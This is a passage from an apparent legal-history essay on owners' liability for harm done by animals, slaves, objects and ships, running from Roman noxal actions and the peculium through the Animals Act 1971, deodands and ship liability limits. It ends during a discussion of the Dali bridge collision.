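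Provocation could be hard to judge when nobody had seen how a fight began. The Eshnunna rule avoided this by splitting the loss between the owners, whichever ox had started the fight. Roman law placed the whole loss on one owner, which is fairer when a court can establish which ox was the aggressor but arbitrary otherwise.

In Roman law, a free person hurt by an animal could recover medical costs and the value of lost work, but nothing for disfigurement, because Gaius thought that a free body had no price. Maimonides' code of Jewish law, the *Mishneh Torah* (*Damages to Property*), has nearly the opposite rule. The owner pays half or all of the damage, depending on the animal's record, but does not pay the separate sums for pain, medical care, lost work and humiliation that a human attacker would owe.

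### The escaped bear and the aediles' edict

The action for pauperies did not cover wild animals. If a bear escaped and hurt someone, the victim could not sue the person who had kept it.

Ulpian gives two reasons why the former owner of an escaped bear is not liable under the action for pauperies. A bear is naturally fierce, so it is not acting contrary to its nature when it attacks somebody. A wild animal also stops belonging to anyone once it escapes, and the action can be brought only against an owner. Because nobody owned the escaped bear, anyone who killed it could keep the carcass.

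The result is perverse as a safety rule, because a man whose ox gored a neighbour had to pay or give up the ox, while a man whose bear got loose owed nothing under this action. Holmes, in *Early Forms of Liability*, uses the rule as evidence that the old law was aimed at the offending animal and not at a careless owner. A court looking for carelessness would hardly have excused the man who kept the bear.

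The aediles, the magistrates responsible for streets and markets, filled part of the gap. According to Justinian's *Institutes*, their edict forbade people to keep a dog, boar, bear or lion where the public commonly passed. If the animal hurt a free person, the owner had to pay whatever the judge thought fair. If it damaged property, the owner paid double the loss. In the version that Yaron translates, the edict also set the payment for a free person's death at 200 solidi (gold coins).

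These payments did not depend on the animal's value, and the owner could not avoid them by surrendering it. The wrong was keeping the animal in a dangerous place, so the owner was presumably still liable even though a bear stopped being his when it broke its chain. The edict did not help someone who met a bear that had escaped from a remote estate. If a domestic animal did damage near a road, the victim could sue under both the edict and the action for pauperies.

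### The scienter rule

Medieval English law had forms of surrender too, such as the 1333 rule on dogs that killed sheep. Holmes also quotes an old Scottish lawbook that distinguishes wild horses from tame ones. If a wild or headstrong horse carried a man over a cliff or into water and he drowned, the king took the horse. The king had no claim to a tame horse if a foolish rider spurred it into the water and drowned, because the horse was not at fault.

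English courts later applied the scienter rule (*scienter* is Latin for "knowingly"), under which the keeper of a normally harmless animal is liable without fault only if he knew that it had a dangerous tendency. They did not require proof of this knowledge for species that are wild by nature, such as bears, because they presumed that anyone who kept one knew it was dangerous.

Here is what the owner of an ox worth 200 would pay for a goring that did 500 of damage, if he was not careless:

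| | Ox with no record | Ox with a record that the owner knew of |
|---|---|---|
| Mishnah | 200 | 500 |
| Pauperies | 200 | 200 |
| Scienter rule | 0 | 500 |

Under the scienter rule, the first victim bears the entire loss, but once the owner knows the animal is dangerous, his liability has no limit. This gives owners a reason not to find out whether their animals are dangerous. A dog owner who never asks why the postman avoids his dog is in a better legal position than one who asks and learns that it bites. This was less of a problem in the Babylonian and rabbinic systems, where officials or witnesses gave the owner notice whether or not he asked.

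Holmes reports a common argument that a keeper who knew his animal was dangerous should pay for the harm it does, even if he was careful at the time, because he was already at fault for keeping it. This argument is convincing for a pet bear but less so for a bad-tempered working horse, which its owner may have good reasons to keep.

The idea behind the Roman bear case was still in use in England centuries later. In 1676 a judge, Twisden, said that if a tame fox got loose and went wild again, its former keeper was not answerable for what it did afterwards. The lawyer who argued in *May v Burdett* (1846) that an escaped monkey had no owner relied on the same idea. He lost, and the case became a leading authority for holding keepers of dangerous animals liable without proof of negligence.

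### Is the first bite free?

Under the scienter rule, an owner could be liable for his dog's first bite if he already knew that it tended to attack people. This is partly why the common summary of the rule, that every dog is allowed one bite, is misleading. In *Worth v Gilling* (1866), it was enough that the dog used to rush at people and try to bite them, though nobody proved that it had succeeded.

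The summary can also overstate owners' liability. As Holmes states the rule, the owner must have notice of the animal's tendency to do the particular harm complained of. In *Glanville v Sutton* (1928), a horse bit a man. Its owner knew that it bit other horses, but the court held that this was not knowledge that it would bite people. The Mishnah makes the same distinction by treating an animal's record with each kind of victim separately.

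Victims can also sue for negligence. *Animals*, an Oxford University Press chapter that accompanies a tort law textbook, cites *Draper v Hodder* (1972), in which a pack of terriers bit a neighbour's child. The owner was liable because he had failed to control or train the pack adequately. In a negligence claim, the victim must prove carelessness, but not that the keeper knew any one dog was vicious.

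For some kinds of damage, owners have long been liable whether or not they knew their animal was likely to cause it. The common law made them strictly liable when their cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land and ate the crops, because cattle naturally stray and eat. Legislation made dog owners strictly liable for attacks on livestock, including a dog's first, though they may escape liability for its first attack on a person.

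### The Animals Act 1971

The *Animals Act 1971* replaced the scienter rule in England and Wales with a statutory version. It applies to the animal's keeper, meaning anyone who owns or possesses the animal. If a child under 16 owns or possesses it, the head of the child's household is also a keeper, so a parent cannot avoid liability by registering a dog in a child's name.

A species is dangerous under the Act if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are either likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or likely to make any damage they cause severe. The keeper is liable for any damage the animal does, even if it has never caused harm before. This includes harm unrelated to what makes the species dangerous, such as Oxford University Press's example of an elephant that stumbles.

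The Act also reverses the Roman rule about the escaped bear. A keeper who loses ownership or possession of an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes its keeper, so a person whose bear escapes is liable for the harm it does while loose.

For all other species, including dogs and horses, section 2(2) makes the keeper liable if three conditions hold:

1. The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any damage of this kind that it did cause was likely to be severe.
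2. That likelihood was due to characteristics that are not normal in the species, or that are normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew of those characteristics. It is also enough if an employee in charge of the animal knew, or a child under 16 in the household who was also its keeper.

A dog that attacks strangers in the street meets all three conditions if its keeper knows about the habit, because it is likely to bite somebody and most dogs do not behave like that. So far, the section repeats the old scienter rule.

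The second half of the second condition has caused most of the trouble. The barristers' chambers Deka Chambers (2021) reports in a briefing on the section that one appeal judge called it "oracular and opaque" and another, a few months later, called its drafting "grotesque".

### Mirvahedy v Henley

In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a group of horses in a field at night. They broke out and ran onto a main road, where one collided with Mr Mirvahedy's car and injured him. The trial judge found that the owners had not been negligent about the fencing. Nothing suggested that these horses were unusually nervous, and any horse might have bolted if it were frightened badly enough.

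The House of Lords had to decide whether that normality protected the owners. On one reading of section 2(2), it did, because bolting in terror is normal for a horse and strict liability is meant for animals more dangerous than the rest of their species. On the other reading, it did not, because horses normally bolt only in particular circumstances, such as extreme fright, and the second condition expressly covers characteristics of that kind.

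The judges chose the second reading by three to two, and the owners had to pay. They were liable because they knew how frightened horses behave, even if they knew nothing bad about their own horses.

The majority's reading fits the words of the section better. If behaviour that is normal in the circumstances never counted, the phrase about particular times and circumstances would have very little effect. The drawback is that almost any dangerous act by a domestic animal occurs in some particular circumstances. If a lawyer describes them narrowly enough, the second condition excludes hardly anything, and keepers of ordinary animals become almost strictly liable for any severe damage. On the other hand, somebody had to bear Mr Mirvahedy's loss, and the owners had chosen to keep horses near a road, while he had only driven along it.

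Later cases show how far this reading extends. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2008), a keeper was liable for injuries caused by a rearing horse that had no record of rearing. The Court of Appeal looked at what horses as a species can be expected to do. In *McKenny v Foster* (2008), a cow caused damage when it became disturbed after being separated from its calf. Its owner was not liable because there was no evidence that cows in general become excessively agitated in that situation. In 2012 the appeal judge Lewison complained that the section now produced regular claims over unexceptional riding accidents.

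Defences limit the effect of these decisions. A keeper is not liable to someone who fully understood the risk and chose to run it, as experienced riders often do. In *Cummings v Granger* (1977), an Alsatian guarding a scrapyard bit a trespasser. The dog's behaviour satisfied section 2(2), because Alsatians behave that way when used as guard dogs. But the trespasser's claim failed because she had known about the dog and it was reasonable to keep one there to protect the yard. Employees get more protection, because the Act does not treat them as voluntarily accepting risks that come with the job. When a tiger killed a zookeeper, the zookeeper's dependants could therefore recover damages.

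### Tendencies of the species and of the individual

What a keeper must have known to be liable depends on whether the danger comes from the species or from the individual animal. Bears are dangerous as a species, so a bear's keeper is liable without proof of what he knew. If a dog attacks strangers, the danger comes from that particular dog, so its keeper is liable only if he knew about it. The keeper of a horse that bolts need only have known how horses in general react to fright. Almost everyone who keeps horses knows this, so the knowledge requirement gives them very little protection.

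The choice of comparison group can also decide a case. The Act's definition of "species" includes sub-species, and in *Curtis v Betts* (1990) the Court of Appeal seems to have treated dog breeds as sub-species. An aggressive dog from a naturally aggressive breed is abnormal among dogs but normal for its breed, so its keeper could escape liability because he chose a fierce breed. This is an odd result for a law about dangerous animals. The keepers of the bull mastiff in *Curtis* were still liable because the dog was defending what it regarded as its territory. The court counted this as a particular circumstance, much as the House of Lords later did with the frightened horses.

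### What happens to the animal

The nearest thing to surrender in the *Animals Act 1971* concerns straying livestock, since section 2 does not require anyone to hand over a dog or a horse to its victim. A landowner who finds someone else's sheep eating his crops may detain them. After 14 days he may sell them at a market or public auction, provided the owner has not paid for the damage and the cost of keeping them and no lawsuit over the matter is pending. In England, a stray horse becomes the property of the person detaining it after 96 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays.

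The sale works as security for the debt. If sheep that sell for 500 have done 300 of damage and cost 50 to keep and sell, their owner gets 150 back. A Roman owner who surrendered an ox worth more than the damage got nothing back. If the damage is 800, nothing in the Act limits the owner's liability to the 500 the sheep were worth.

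## The peculium: a master's liability limited to a fund

Noxal surrender covered wrongs committed by slaves. Roman slaves also ran shops, farms and ships, and the people who sold them goods or lent them money needed a way to get paid. The praetors gave these creditors six kinds of lawsuit against the master. The best known capped the master's liability at the value of the peculium, a fund that he let the slave manage. Heine and Quintavalla note a proposal for a digital peculium for AI.

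### The gap in the old law

Under the old civil law, masters were not liable on their slaves' contracts because a contract bound only the people who made it. In Scott's translation of *The Digest or Pandects, Book XV* (1932), Ulpian writes that a slave cannot owe anything and nobody can owe him anything, but that his master can collect what outsiders "owe" the slave. Suppose a slave named Stichus ran a wine shop. His master could sue a customer for the price of wine bought on credit, but a grower who sold Stichus wine on credit and was not paid could sue neither Stichus nor the master, who now owned the wine.

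A slave's debt did have some legal effect, as what the jurists called a natural obligation. A guarantor could back it, and nobody could reclaim the money once the slave had paid. A cautious grower could ask for a guarantor or for cash. But a shop that has to pay cash for everything is hard to run, so the old rule was also bad for masters. Heine and Quintavalla think the problem became serious after the second century BC, when conquest brought many more slaves into Roman households and masters put them in charge of businesses.

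### What the peculium was

The jurist Tubero defined the peculium as what a slave has apart from his master's accounts, with the master's permission, after subtracting whatever the slave owes the master. Ulpian connects the word with a small sum of money, but under the *Digest* the fund could include land, debts owed by outsiders, and other slaves with funds of their own. It also included clothes that the master gave a slave for good, but not clothes he lent him for waiting at table.

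The master legally owned the whole peculium, including what the slave had saved by his own thrift. According to Andreas Fleckner's abstract in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Peculium* (2013), the arrangement gave the slave some financial independence and let the master take part in business indirectly, at less risk. Some slaves paid their masters for their freedom with money that may already have belonged to the masters.

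Adding property to the fund was harder than withdrawing it. Paul explains that a master who wanted to add property had to deliver it, or treat it as delivered if the slave already held it. Merely recording a debt to the slave in his accounts had no effect if there was no real debt. To withdraw property, he only had to make clear that he no longer wanted the slave to have it.

The jurists disagreed about whether a peculium needed a formal grant. Ulpian thought it enough that the master had not taken the property away, though the slave needed express permission to manage it freely. The master had to know roughly what was in the fund, but not every item, and anything the slave had stolen from him did not count. If the master freed the slave without taking the fund back, the slave kept it, but he could not sue people who owed money to the fund unless the master transferred those claims to him.

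### Six ways to sue the master

Heine and Quintavalla sort the six actions by whether they limited the master's liability:

| Action | What triggers it | How much the master owes |
|---|---|---|
| *Quod iussu* (by order) | The master authorises the deal, or approves it afterwards | The whole debt, within what he authorised |
| *Institoria* (shop manager) | The master puts the slave in charge of a shop or other business, and the deal is part of that business | The whole debt |
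| *Exercitoria* (ship's master) | The person running a ship appoints the slave as its captain, and the deal is part of the captain's job | The whole debt |
| *De peculio* (the fund) | The slave makes a contract and has a fund | Up to the value of the fund, after subtracting what the slave owes the master |
| *De in rem verso* (benefit received) | The slave uses what he received for the master's affairs | Up to the amount used in this way |
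| *Tributoria* (distribution) | The master knows that the slave is trading with the fund | A proportional share of the trading stock for each creditor |

Some scholars doubt that the tributoria belongs in this group. Under it, unlike the others, the master first divides the stock himself, and a creditor sues only if his share is too small.

### Unlimited liability within the master's authority

Gaius justifies full liability for deals made on the master's order by saying that the outsider relied on the master's credit, not the slave's. The order could be a letter, a message or a few spoken words. It could be very broad, as in Ulpian's example of a master who invites someone to do any business he likes with Stichus "at my risk". The master was liable only within the terms of the order. If he authorised a loan at 6 per cent interest and the slave promised 8, the lender could claim only 6 per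 cent from the master under this action.

A shop manager's authority came from his job, so a slave appointed only to sell goods did not bind his master by buying them. A master could also warn the public not to deal with a particular slave, but Ulpian sets strict conditions for the warning in Book XIV of the *Digest*, also in Scott's translation. The notice had to hang in front of the shop, in plain letters legible from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. A customer who could not read was still bound by it. The master was liable again if rain washed the notice away, and also if he kept changing his mind about whom the slave could deal with.

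Outsiders needed more protection when dealing with a ship's captain than with a shop manager. Ulpian observes that people can usually look into a manager's position first, but often have no time to investigate a captain in port. A deputy appointed by the captain could therefore bind the ship's operator, even if the operator had expressly forbidden the appointment. But the captain could bind the operator only within the job he was given, so a captain instructed to carry vegetables or hemp did not bind the operator by agreeing to carry marble.

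Lenders also had to take some care. Africanus considers a captain who borrows money for repairs. The lender did not have to prove that the captain had spent the money on the ship, but the ship had to need repairs, and the loan could not far exceed their cost. A loan to buy a sail on an island where nobody sold sails would also be suspect. If the captain borrowed honestly and later pocketed the money, his principal bore the loss because he had chosen the captain.

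These rules covered free managers and captains as well as slaves. In the purchasing-agent case, the supplier would argue that the firm appointed the agent to buy stock and that this was a purchase of stock. A Roman who had sold goods to a shop manager would have made a similar argument.

### Liability up to the fund

The action on the peculium did not depend on the master's consent. Gaius says in the *Digest* that it was available even if the master had forbidden people to deal with the slave. A notice forbidding business with the slave Januarius protected his master from the shop-manager action but not from the action on the peculium. A master could therefore avoid unlimited liability by warning people, but he remained liable up to the value of the fund for as long as the slave had one.

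To calculate the limit, the judge first subtracted whatever the slave owed the master or other members of his household. Ulpian explains that the law presumes the master acted before the other creditors, as if he had already sued his own slave. The judge valued the fund when he gave judgment, not when the lawsuit began. If the fund was too small to cover the debt at that point and grew later, the creditor could sue again for the rest.

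The master could not escape liability by emptying the fund when he expected a lawsuit. If he took property out to cheat creditors, or let the slave run down the business at their expense, the judge added the missing amount back. Paying another genuine creditor first was not fraud.

A creditor could sue at any time while the slave remained in the master's power. If the slave died, or the master sold or freed him, the creditor had one more year to sue that master. A noxal claim, by contrast, usually ended when the slave died.

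Because his liability was limited to the peculium, a master could let a slave trade without watching him closely, but he also had a reason to tolerate bad gambles. Suppose a venture has an even chance of making 200 or losing 300. On average it loses 50. But a master who keeps the gains and can lose only a fund of 100 makes 50 on average, because creditors bear the other 200 if the venture fails.

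### Benefit received

If the fund was too small to cover a debt, the creditor could still recover from the master whatever the slave had used for the master's affairs. Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces, uses 5,000 to pay his master's creditor and spends the rest on something else. The master owes the first 5,000 in full and the other 5,000 only up to the value of the fund.

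Much of the discussion in the *Digest* is about what counts as a benefit. Grain that a slave bought to feed the household counted even if it burned in the master's granary before anyone ate it. Decorative stucco did not count unless the master had agreed to it, because a master should not have to pay for something he would not have bought himself. But he had to let the creditor remove it if this could be done without damaging the house.

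Debts between master and slave affected the result here too. If a slave who owed his master 30 borrowed 40 and paid it to the master's creditor, the master had benefited by only 10, because the first 30 repaid what the slave owed him.

Alfenus describes a slave who leased land from his master and received oxen with it. The oxen were unsuitable, so the master told him to sell them and buy others. The slave bought new oxen but did not pay for them, and his fund was later empty once his debts to his master were subtracted. The seller could recover only the amount by which the new oxen were worth more than the old ones had sold for. If the old oxen had sold for 20 and the new ones were worth 25, the seller would have received 5, while the master kept oxen worth 25.

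### Dividing the trading stock

Under the tributoria, a master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund lost his right to be paid first. He had to share the trading stock with the slave's business creditors in proportion to what each was owed. According to Ulpian in the *Digest*, the master did not have to approve of the trade, only to know of it and not object.

Suppose Stichus's fund holds 100, all of it trading stock. He owes his master 30 and outsiders 120, all for the business: 80 to a wine grower and 40 to a potter. Under the action on the peculium, the master subtracts his 30 first, which leaves 70. As with noxal surrender, the first creditor to obtain judgment is paid first. Under the tributoria, claims of 150 compete for 100, so everyone receives two thirds of what he is owed:

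| | Master | Grower (owed 80) | Potter (owed 40) | Outsiders together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De peculio, grower wins first | 30 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| De peculio, potter wins first | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Tributoria | 20 | 53⅓ | 26⅔ | 80 |

The outside creditors as a group recover more under the tributoria, but the first of them to obtain judgment would recover more under the action on the peculium. A creditor had to choose one action for each claim.

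The tributoria also covered only the assets of the business. Justinian's *Institutes* points out that a slave might trade with a quarter of his fund and keep the rest in land, slaves or loans. If 40 of Stichus's 100 were trading stock, the outsiders would share 32 under the tributoria but 70 under the action on the peculium. In this example, they would gain from the tributoria only if the stock were worth more than 87.5.

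In Julian's example, the stock was worth 30, the master had lent the slave 15, and two other creditors had lent 30 between them. The master took his 15 in full and left them the other 15, although each of the three should have received 10. The creditors could use the tributoria to recover the missing 5. A master who did not want to divide the stock himself could offer to hand it over, and the praetor would then appoint someone else to distribute it.

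Ulpian thought that if a slave had two shops, the stock of each should be divided separately, so that creditors of one shop were not paid from the other's goods. He applied the same reasoning to a slave who made cloaks and also wove linen, because the creditors of each trade had trusted that business more than the slave himself.

A master who knew about his slave's trading lost only his priority over the other creditors, whereas he could be liable in full if he knew about a delict. The jurists made the same distinction when a slave ran a ship on his own account. The master owed the whole debt if he consented. If he merely knew, the creditors had the actio tributoria, and if he did not know, they had the action on the peculium.

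### Contracts, not delicts

The peculium limited a master's liability for his slave's contracts but not for the slave's delicts, a distinction that modern comparisons often overlook. Gaius explains that the victim of a theft or an injury brought a noxal action instead.

The two limits could be very different. Suppose Stichus is a skilled craftsman worth 200, has a fund of 10 and does 150 of damage to a stranger's property. His master has to pay 150 or give him up. If Stichus instead fails to pay a supplier 150, and his master neither authorised the deal nor benefited from it, the supplier can recover at most 10.

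Ulpian also separates contract from delict in his discussion of ships in the *Digest*. Someone who made a contract with an ordinary sailor could not sue the person running the ship, but someone wronged by a sailor could. He reasons that a person who hires sailors does not invite the public to make contracts with them but should make sure that they are not careless or dishonest.

The two kinds of liability affected each other. According to Ulpian in the *Digest*, a master who paid damages in a noxal action could subtract them from the peculium before paying contract creditors, while one who surrendered the slave could subtract nothing. In the earlier example, Stichus was worth 30 and killed two mules worth 50, so his master would normally surrender him. But if Stichus also had the fund of 100 and debts of 150 described above, the master could pay the 50 and subtract 80 from the fund instead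 of 30. Stichus's suppliers would then get 20 instead of 70 under the action on the peculium, and the master would keep Stichus at no cost to himself. This consequence follows from the jurists' rules, though they do not mention it.

A son's delict could also lead to a claim on his fund, because the victim could sue him personally. Ulpian says in the *Digest*'s chapter on noxal actions that if a court condemned the son, his father became liable on the peculium. If the son owed 50 for a theft and his fund held 20, the victim could collect 20 from the father and pursue the son for the rest. The jurist Marcellus explained that a judgment worked like a new contract, so it did not matter that the original claim was for a wrong. A judgment against a slave had no such effect, so a victim could not use this route to reach a slave's fund.

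### Which action came first?

Historians disagree about the order in which the praetors created the six actions. Some think the actions for ship's captains and shop managers were the oldest, which would mean that unlimited liability came first. Others think the action on the peculium came first.

The ancient texts do not show which of these actions came first. Gaius starts with the action based on the master's order and says the praetor granted two more "on the same principle", but he may only be using an order convenient for students. Ulpian says it was fair to make the person running a ship liable in the same way as someone who appoints a shop manager. This might mean that the shop-manager action already existed, or might only be a comparison.

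Servius and his pupils, writing in the first century BC, already discuss shop managers, ship's captains, the peculium and benefits to the master, so these four actions must date from then or earlier. The tributoria was probably a later correction, because it removes a privilege that the master had under the action on the peculium.

### Was it an early limited company?

A speaker in the Federalist Society's *The Modern Corporation's Roman Law Roots* calls the peculium the origin of the limited liability corporation. It resembles one in that the master set aside some property for a business and, if he stayed out of its dealings, could usually lose no more than that property. Masters relied on this limit in practice. Zwalve's *Callistus's Case* describes a man who asked the emperor Alexander Severus in about AD 222 whether he could sue a slave's owner for more than the fund contained. Under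 the rules above, the man would have needed to show something more, such as an order, an appointment or a benefit to the owner.

*Early elements of the corporate form* argues that the slave-run business had all the distinctive features of a modern corporation, including limited liability and protection of its assets from the owner's other creditors. It also points out that Rome's praetors created limited liability by raising what owners owed from nothing to the value of the fund, whereas modern company law reduced what owners would otherwise have owed.

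The peculium still differed greatly from a company. A company is a legal person that can own property, owe money and sue, but neither the peculium nor the slave who ran it could do any of these things. The master also ranked ahead of outside creditors unless the tributoria applied, whereas a shareholder who makes an ordinary unsecured loan to a company normally ranks no higher than its other lenders. If Stichus's business had been a company, the outside creditors would therefore have received at least 80, as they would under the tributoria, instead of 70.

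Masters could also withdraw property more freely than shareholders can. Company law usually restricts payments to shareholders if creditors would then go unpaid, whereas a Roman master could take back the whole fund as long as he was not acting fraudulently. This exception gave creditors some protection, but they had to prove his intent.

The most serious disagreement is about what happened if the master went bankrupt. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014), in *Incomplete Organizations*, argue that the slave-run business was not a legal entity, because its creditors had no first claim to its assets. Suppose a master's only asset is a fund of 100. He owes 900 to his own creditors, and his slave owes 100 to suppliers. If the business were a company, the suppliers would receive the whole 100. If they share it with the master's creditors in proportion to their claims, they receive 10.

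Ulpian's rule about keeping two shops separate reserves each shop's stock for that shop's creditors, which is some evidence for the opposing view. The rule protects those creditors from the slave's other creditors and from the master's right to be paid first, but Ulpian does not mention the master's own creditors, so Hansmann and his colleagues are more convincing on this point.

Several people could own a slave together and share the profits of his business, like shareholders. But a creditor could sue any one of them for the whole debt, up to the combined value of all the owners' funds, and leave him to recover the others' shares of the debt from them. In *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-run Businesses*, Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci find that most of these businesses were small or medium-sized, and attribute this to problems of internal control and limited access to credit.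 Fleckner, in the abstract reproduced in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Roman Business Associations* (2014), says that Roman law also made it hard to commit capital for long. A company can outlive everyone who runs it, but after Stichus died, his creditors had only a year to sue his master.

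## Forfeited objects and limited liability for ships

Until 1846, if an object or animal caused a person's death in England, its owner forfeited it, or its value, to the Crown. Lawyers called the forfeited thing a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", because the king's almoner was supposed to sell it and spend the money on charity. Ships could be deodands. Under related rules of maritime law, the victim of a collision could have the ship arrested and sold, and the owner could often limit his liability to the ship's value.

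### The deodand

A coroner's jury investigated the death, decided what had caused it and put a value on the object. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Campbell explained the rules to the House of Lords in 1845. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary wagon, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the wagon was moving, the owner forfeited the wagon, the horses and the load. Even an innocent owner lost the object, so Campbell would forfeit his sword if someone took it without permission and killed a man with it.

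*Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler, 2020) shows from coroners' records that medieval juries often used the rule about motion to protect owners. When a mill killed a man in 1377, the jury named only the moving part, worth 3 shillings. When a boy had a seizure on a ship in 1386 and fell onto some rocks, the jury blamed the rocks, which it valued at 4 pence. Other valuations look more like punishment. After a drunken sailor fell to his death from a mast in 1336, the jury valued the rope he had been climbing at 10 shillings, more than the price of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether the jury wanted to punish the shipmaster for not supervising his crew.

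As with noxal surrender, a sale did not defeat the claim. If a horse struck a man and its owner sold it before the man died, the buyer lost the horse. But Kirton-Darling writes in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* that it is unclear whether an owner could choose to pay the thing's value instead of giving it up.

Deodands differed from noxal surrender mainly in that the victim's side had no right to the forfeited object. A deodand went to the Crown, or to a local lord or institution to which the Crown had granted the right, and the dead person's family could only ask for a favour. Kirton-Darling gives examples of families who received one. In 1837 the stuntman Robert Cocking died when his parachute failed, and the Treasury granted the parachute to a fund for his widow. In 1825 the widow of a hairdresser killed by a coach received the £50 deodand on the coach and its horses.

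Shipowners complained about deodands for centuries. In 1377 the House of Commons told the king that forfeitures had ruined many of his subjects and left them unable to build or repair ships. Butler also describes the *Fredeland*, a foreign ship anchored at Great Yarmouth. Some men in a small boat ran into its anchor cable at night and drowned. Officials seized the ship and everything on it, although the merchants aboard knew nothing of the accident. Parliament decided that the ship should not be a deodand. The Crown would make such exceptions, but it refused to give up its right to deodands.

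### Railway deaths and abolition

A locomotive was worth far more than a cart, so railway accidents made deodands expensive. Kirton-Darling quotes a law magazine's report that deodands had risen in 1840 to £500, £800 and finally £2,000. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train hit a landslide at Sonning, and its heavy goods wagons crushed the third-class coaches, which the company had placed near the engine. Nine people died. The jury blamed the company and set the deodand at £1,000.

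By then, juries were using deodands to express disapproval. The Spectator reported in 1840 that a jury had imposed a £10 deodand on a steam carriage to show that it thought such vehicles too dangerous for common roads. Campbell objected that juries had inverted the law. Under the law, an object was forfeited whether or not its owner was careless, but juries imposed a deodand only when they thought the owner negligent.

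Companies could escape paying a deodand because it did not apply to murder or manslaughter, and gross negligence that killed someone was manslaughter. If a jury described gross negligence and imposed a deodand, the Court of Queen's Bench could quash it on the ground that the jury should have accused somebody of a crime. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, once took the Attorney General's advice to make sure that a £2,000 deodand against a railway company would survive, but the court still quashed it.

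A passenger who broke a leg through a railway company's negligence could sue, but if the passenger died, the family had no claim of its own and could not recover even the cost of the funeral. A fatal accident could therefore cost a railway less than an injury. According to Hansard, Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, called deodands "the only security now" against deaths from reckless conduct. For the same reason, Campbell would not abolish them unless Parliament gave families a right to sue. Parliament passed both measures in August 1846.

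Butler attributes the abolition of deodands largely to pressure from railway companies. The companies had an interest in abolition, but Campbell's measures also exposed them to claims from families. According to Hansard, Campbell told the Lords in April 1846 that he had heard the companies would oppose the compensation bill in the Commons, where one company alone could muster eighty votes.

The new claim was less useful than Campbell had hoped. A family had to prove negligence and financial loss in an expensive civil court. Workers' families did especially badly, because judges treated signing an employment contract as accepting the risks of the job.

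### Suing the ship

An action in rem is a lawsuit against a thing. In the maritime version, the victim names the ship as the defendant and a court officer arrests it in port. Anyone with an interest in the ship may defend the case. If the claim succeeds, the court sells the ship and pays the victim out of the proceeds. The owner usually gets the ship back before any sale by providing a bond or an insurer's guarantee, and the victim then claims against that.

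In *Early Forms of Liability*, Holmes imagines that a leased ship, the *Ticonderoga*, causes a collision. The lessee has put his own captain in charge, so the owner is not at fault and does not employ anyone who is. The victim can still have the ship sold. Yet if a stable hires out a horse and wagon and the customer runs someone over, the victim cannot seize the horse and wagon.

Suppose the collision does $80,000 of damage and the *Ticonderoga* sells for $50,000. The victim receives the $50,000 and can sue the person who leased the ship from the owner for the other $30,000, while the innocent owner loses the ship. If the ship sells for $100,000 instead, the owner gets the remaining $20,000.

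The action in rem is most useful when the owner is far away or hard to identify. If a foreign ship damages a pier in Boston, the pier's owner can sue the ship itself while it is in the harbour, without working out which company owns it or suing that company abroad. This makes the action an obvious model for an AI agent with no known owner.

### Limiting liability to the ship

Under ordinary rules of agency, a shipowner would owe full damages for the wrongs of a captain he had appointed. But medieval maritime law in continental Europe let him end his liability by abandoning the ship and its freight (the money it earned for carrying cargo or passengers).

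The US Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 similarly limits an owner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus its pending freight, unless the fault occurred with the owner's "privity or knowledge". The court in *Hogge v SS Yorkmar* later confirmed that a captain's or crew's negligence does not generally remove the limit. If the owner is a company, courts look at what its managers knew or should have found out.

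This exception is broader than the Roman one, which concerned knowledge of the particular wrong. A company that knowingly sends out a ship with faulty steering can lose its liability limit, even if nobody in the office knew a collision was about to happen.

An owner who wants the limit asks a federal court for it. The court stops all other lawsuits over the accident, invites everyone with a claim to come forward, and divides the fund in proportion to their losses. This is fairer than Ulpian's first-come rule for a slave who had harmed several people.

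The four rules compare as follows:

| | Who receives the thing or its price | Can the owner owe more than that? |
|---|---|---|
| Noxal surrender | The victim | Yes, if he knew of the wrong and could have prevented it |
| Deodand | The Crown or its grantee | Not to the family, until 1846 |
| Action in rem | The victim, up to the damages | Yes, if the owner is also personally liable |
| Limitation Act of 1851 | All claimants, in proportion to their losses | Yes, if the owner had "privity or knowledge" |

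### The Titanic

Because the Act values the ship after the accident, the fund is smallest when the ship is a total loss. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and only fourteen lifeboats survived. Its British owner asked a court in New York to limit its liability to their value plus the money paid for the voyage. The U.S. District Court's *Final Decree* (1916) sets out the figures:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
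| Lifeboats and their equipment | $4,520.00 |
| Freight for cargo | $2,073.13 |
| Passengers' fares | $85,212.41 |
| Total proposed by the owner | $91,805.54 |
| Fund as the court valued it | $97,772.12 |
| The first 651 claims | $16,604,731.63 |

Divided among those claims, the court's fund would have paid about 59 cents for every $100 claimed.

British law based a shipowner's limit on the ship's tonnage, which does not change when the ship sinks, so the American claimants might have expected a larger fund under British law. Judge Hough (1913), in *The Titanic*, called the ship's tonnage "wholly irrelevant" to the American procedure. The case reached the Supreme Court in 1914, and Holmes, by then a justice, wrote the opinion allowing the foreign owner to use the American limit in American courts. He accepted that Congress had not tried to regulate a British ship on the high seas, but reasoned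 that it could restrict what American courts awarded.

After a trial in the summer of 1915, nearly all the claimants contesting the limit settled. The total was $664,000, according to the Library of Congress' *110 Years Later* (2022). That was nearly seven times the fund but only about $4 for every $100 claimed. According to the decree, the disaster happened without the owner's privity or knowledge and the owner owed nothing. But the claimants had agreed to this wording as part of the settlement, so it is weak evidence of what the owner knew.

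In the 1930s Congress added a separate fund, based on tonnage, for deaths and injuries involving most seagoing ships. The money available for property damage claims still depends on what is left of the ship.

### The Dali

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers and blocking the port's main shipping channel. The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million.

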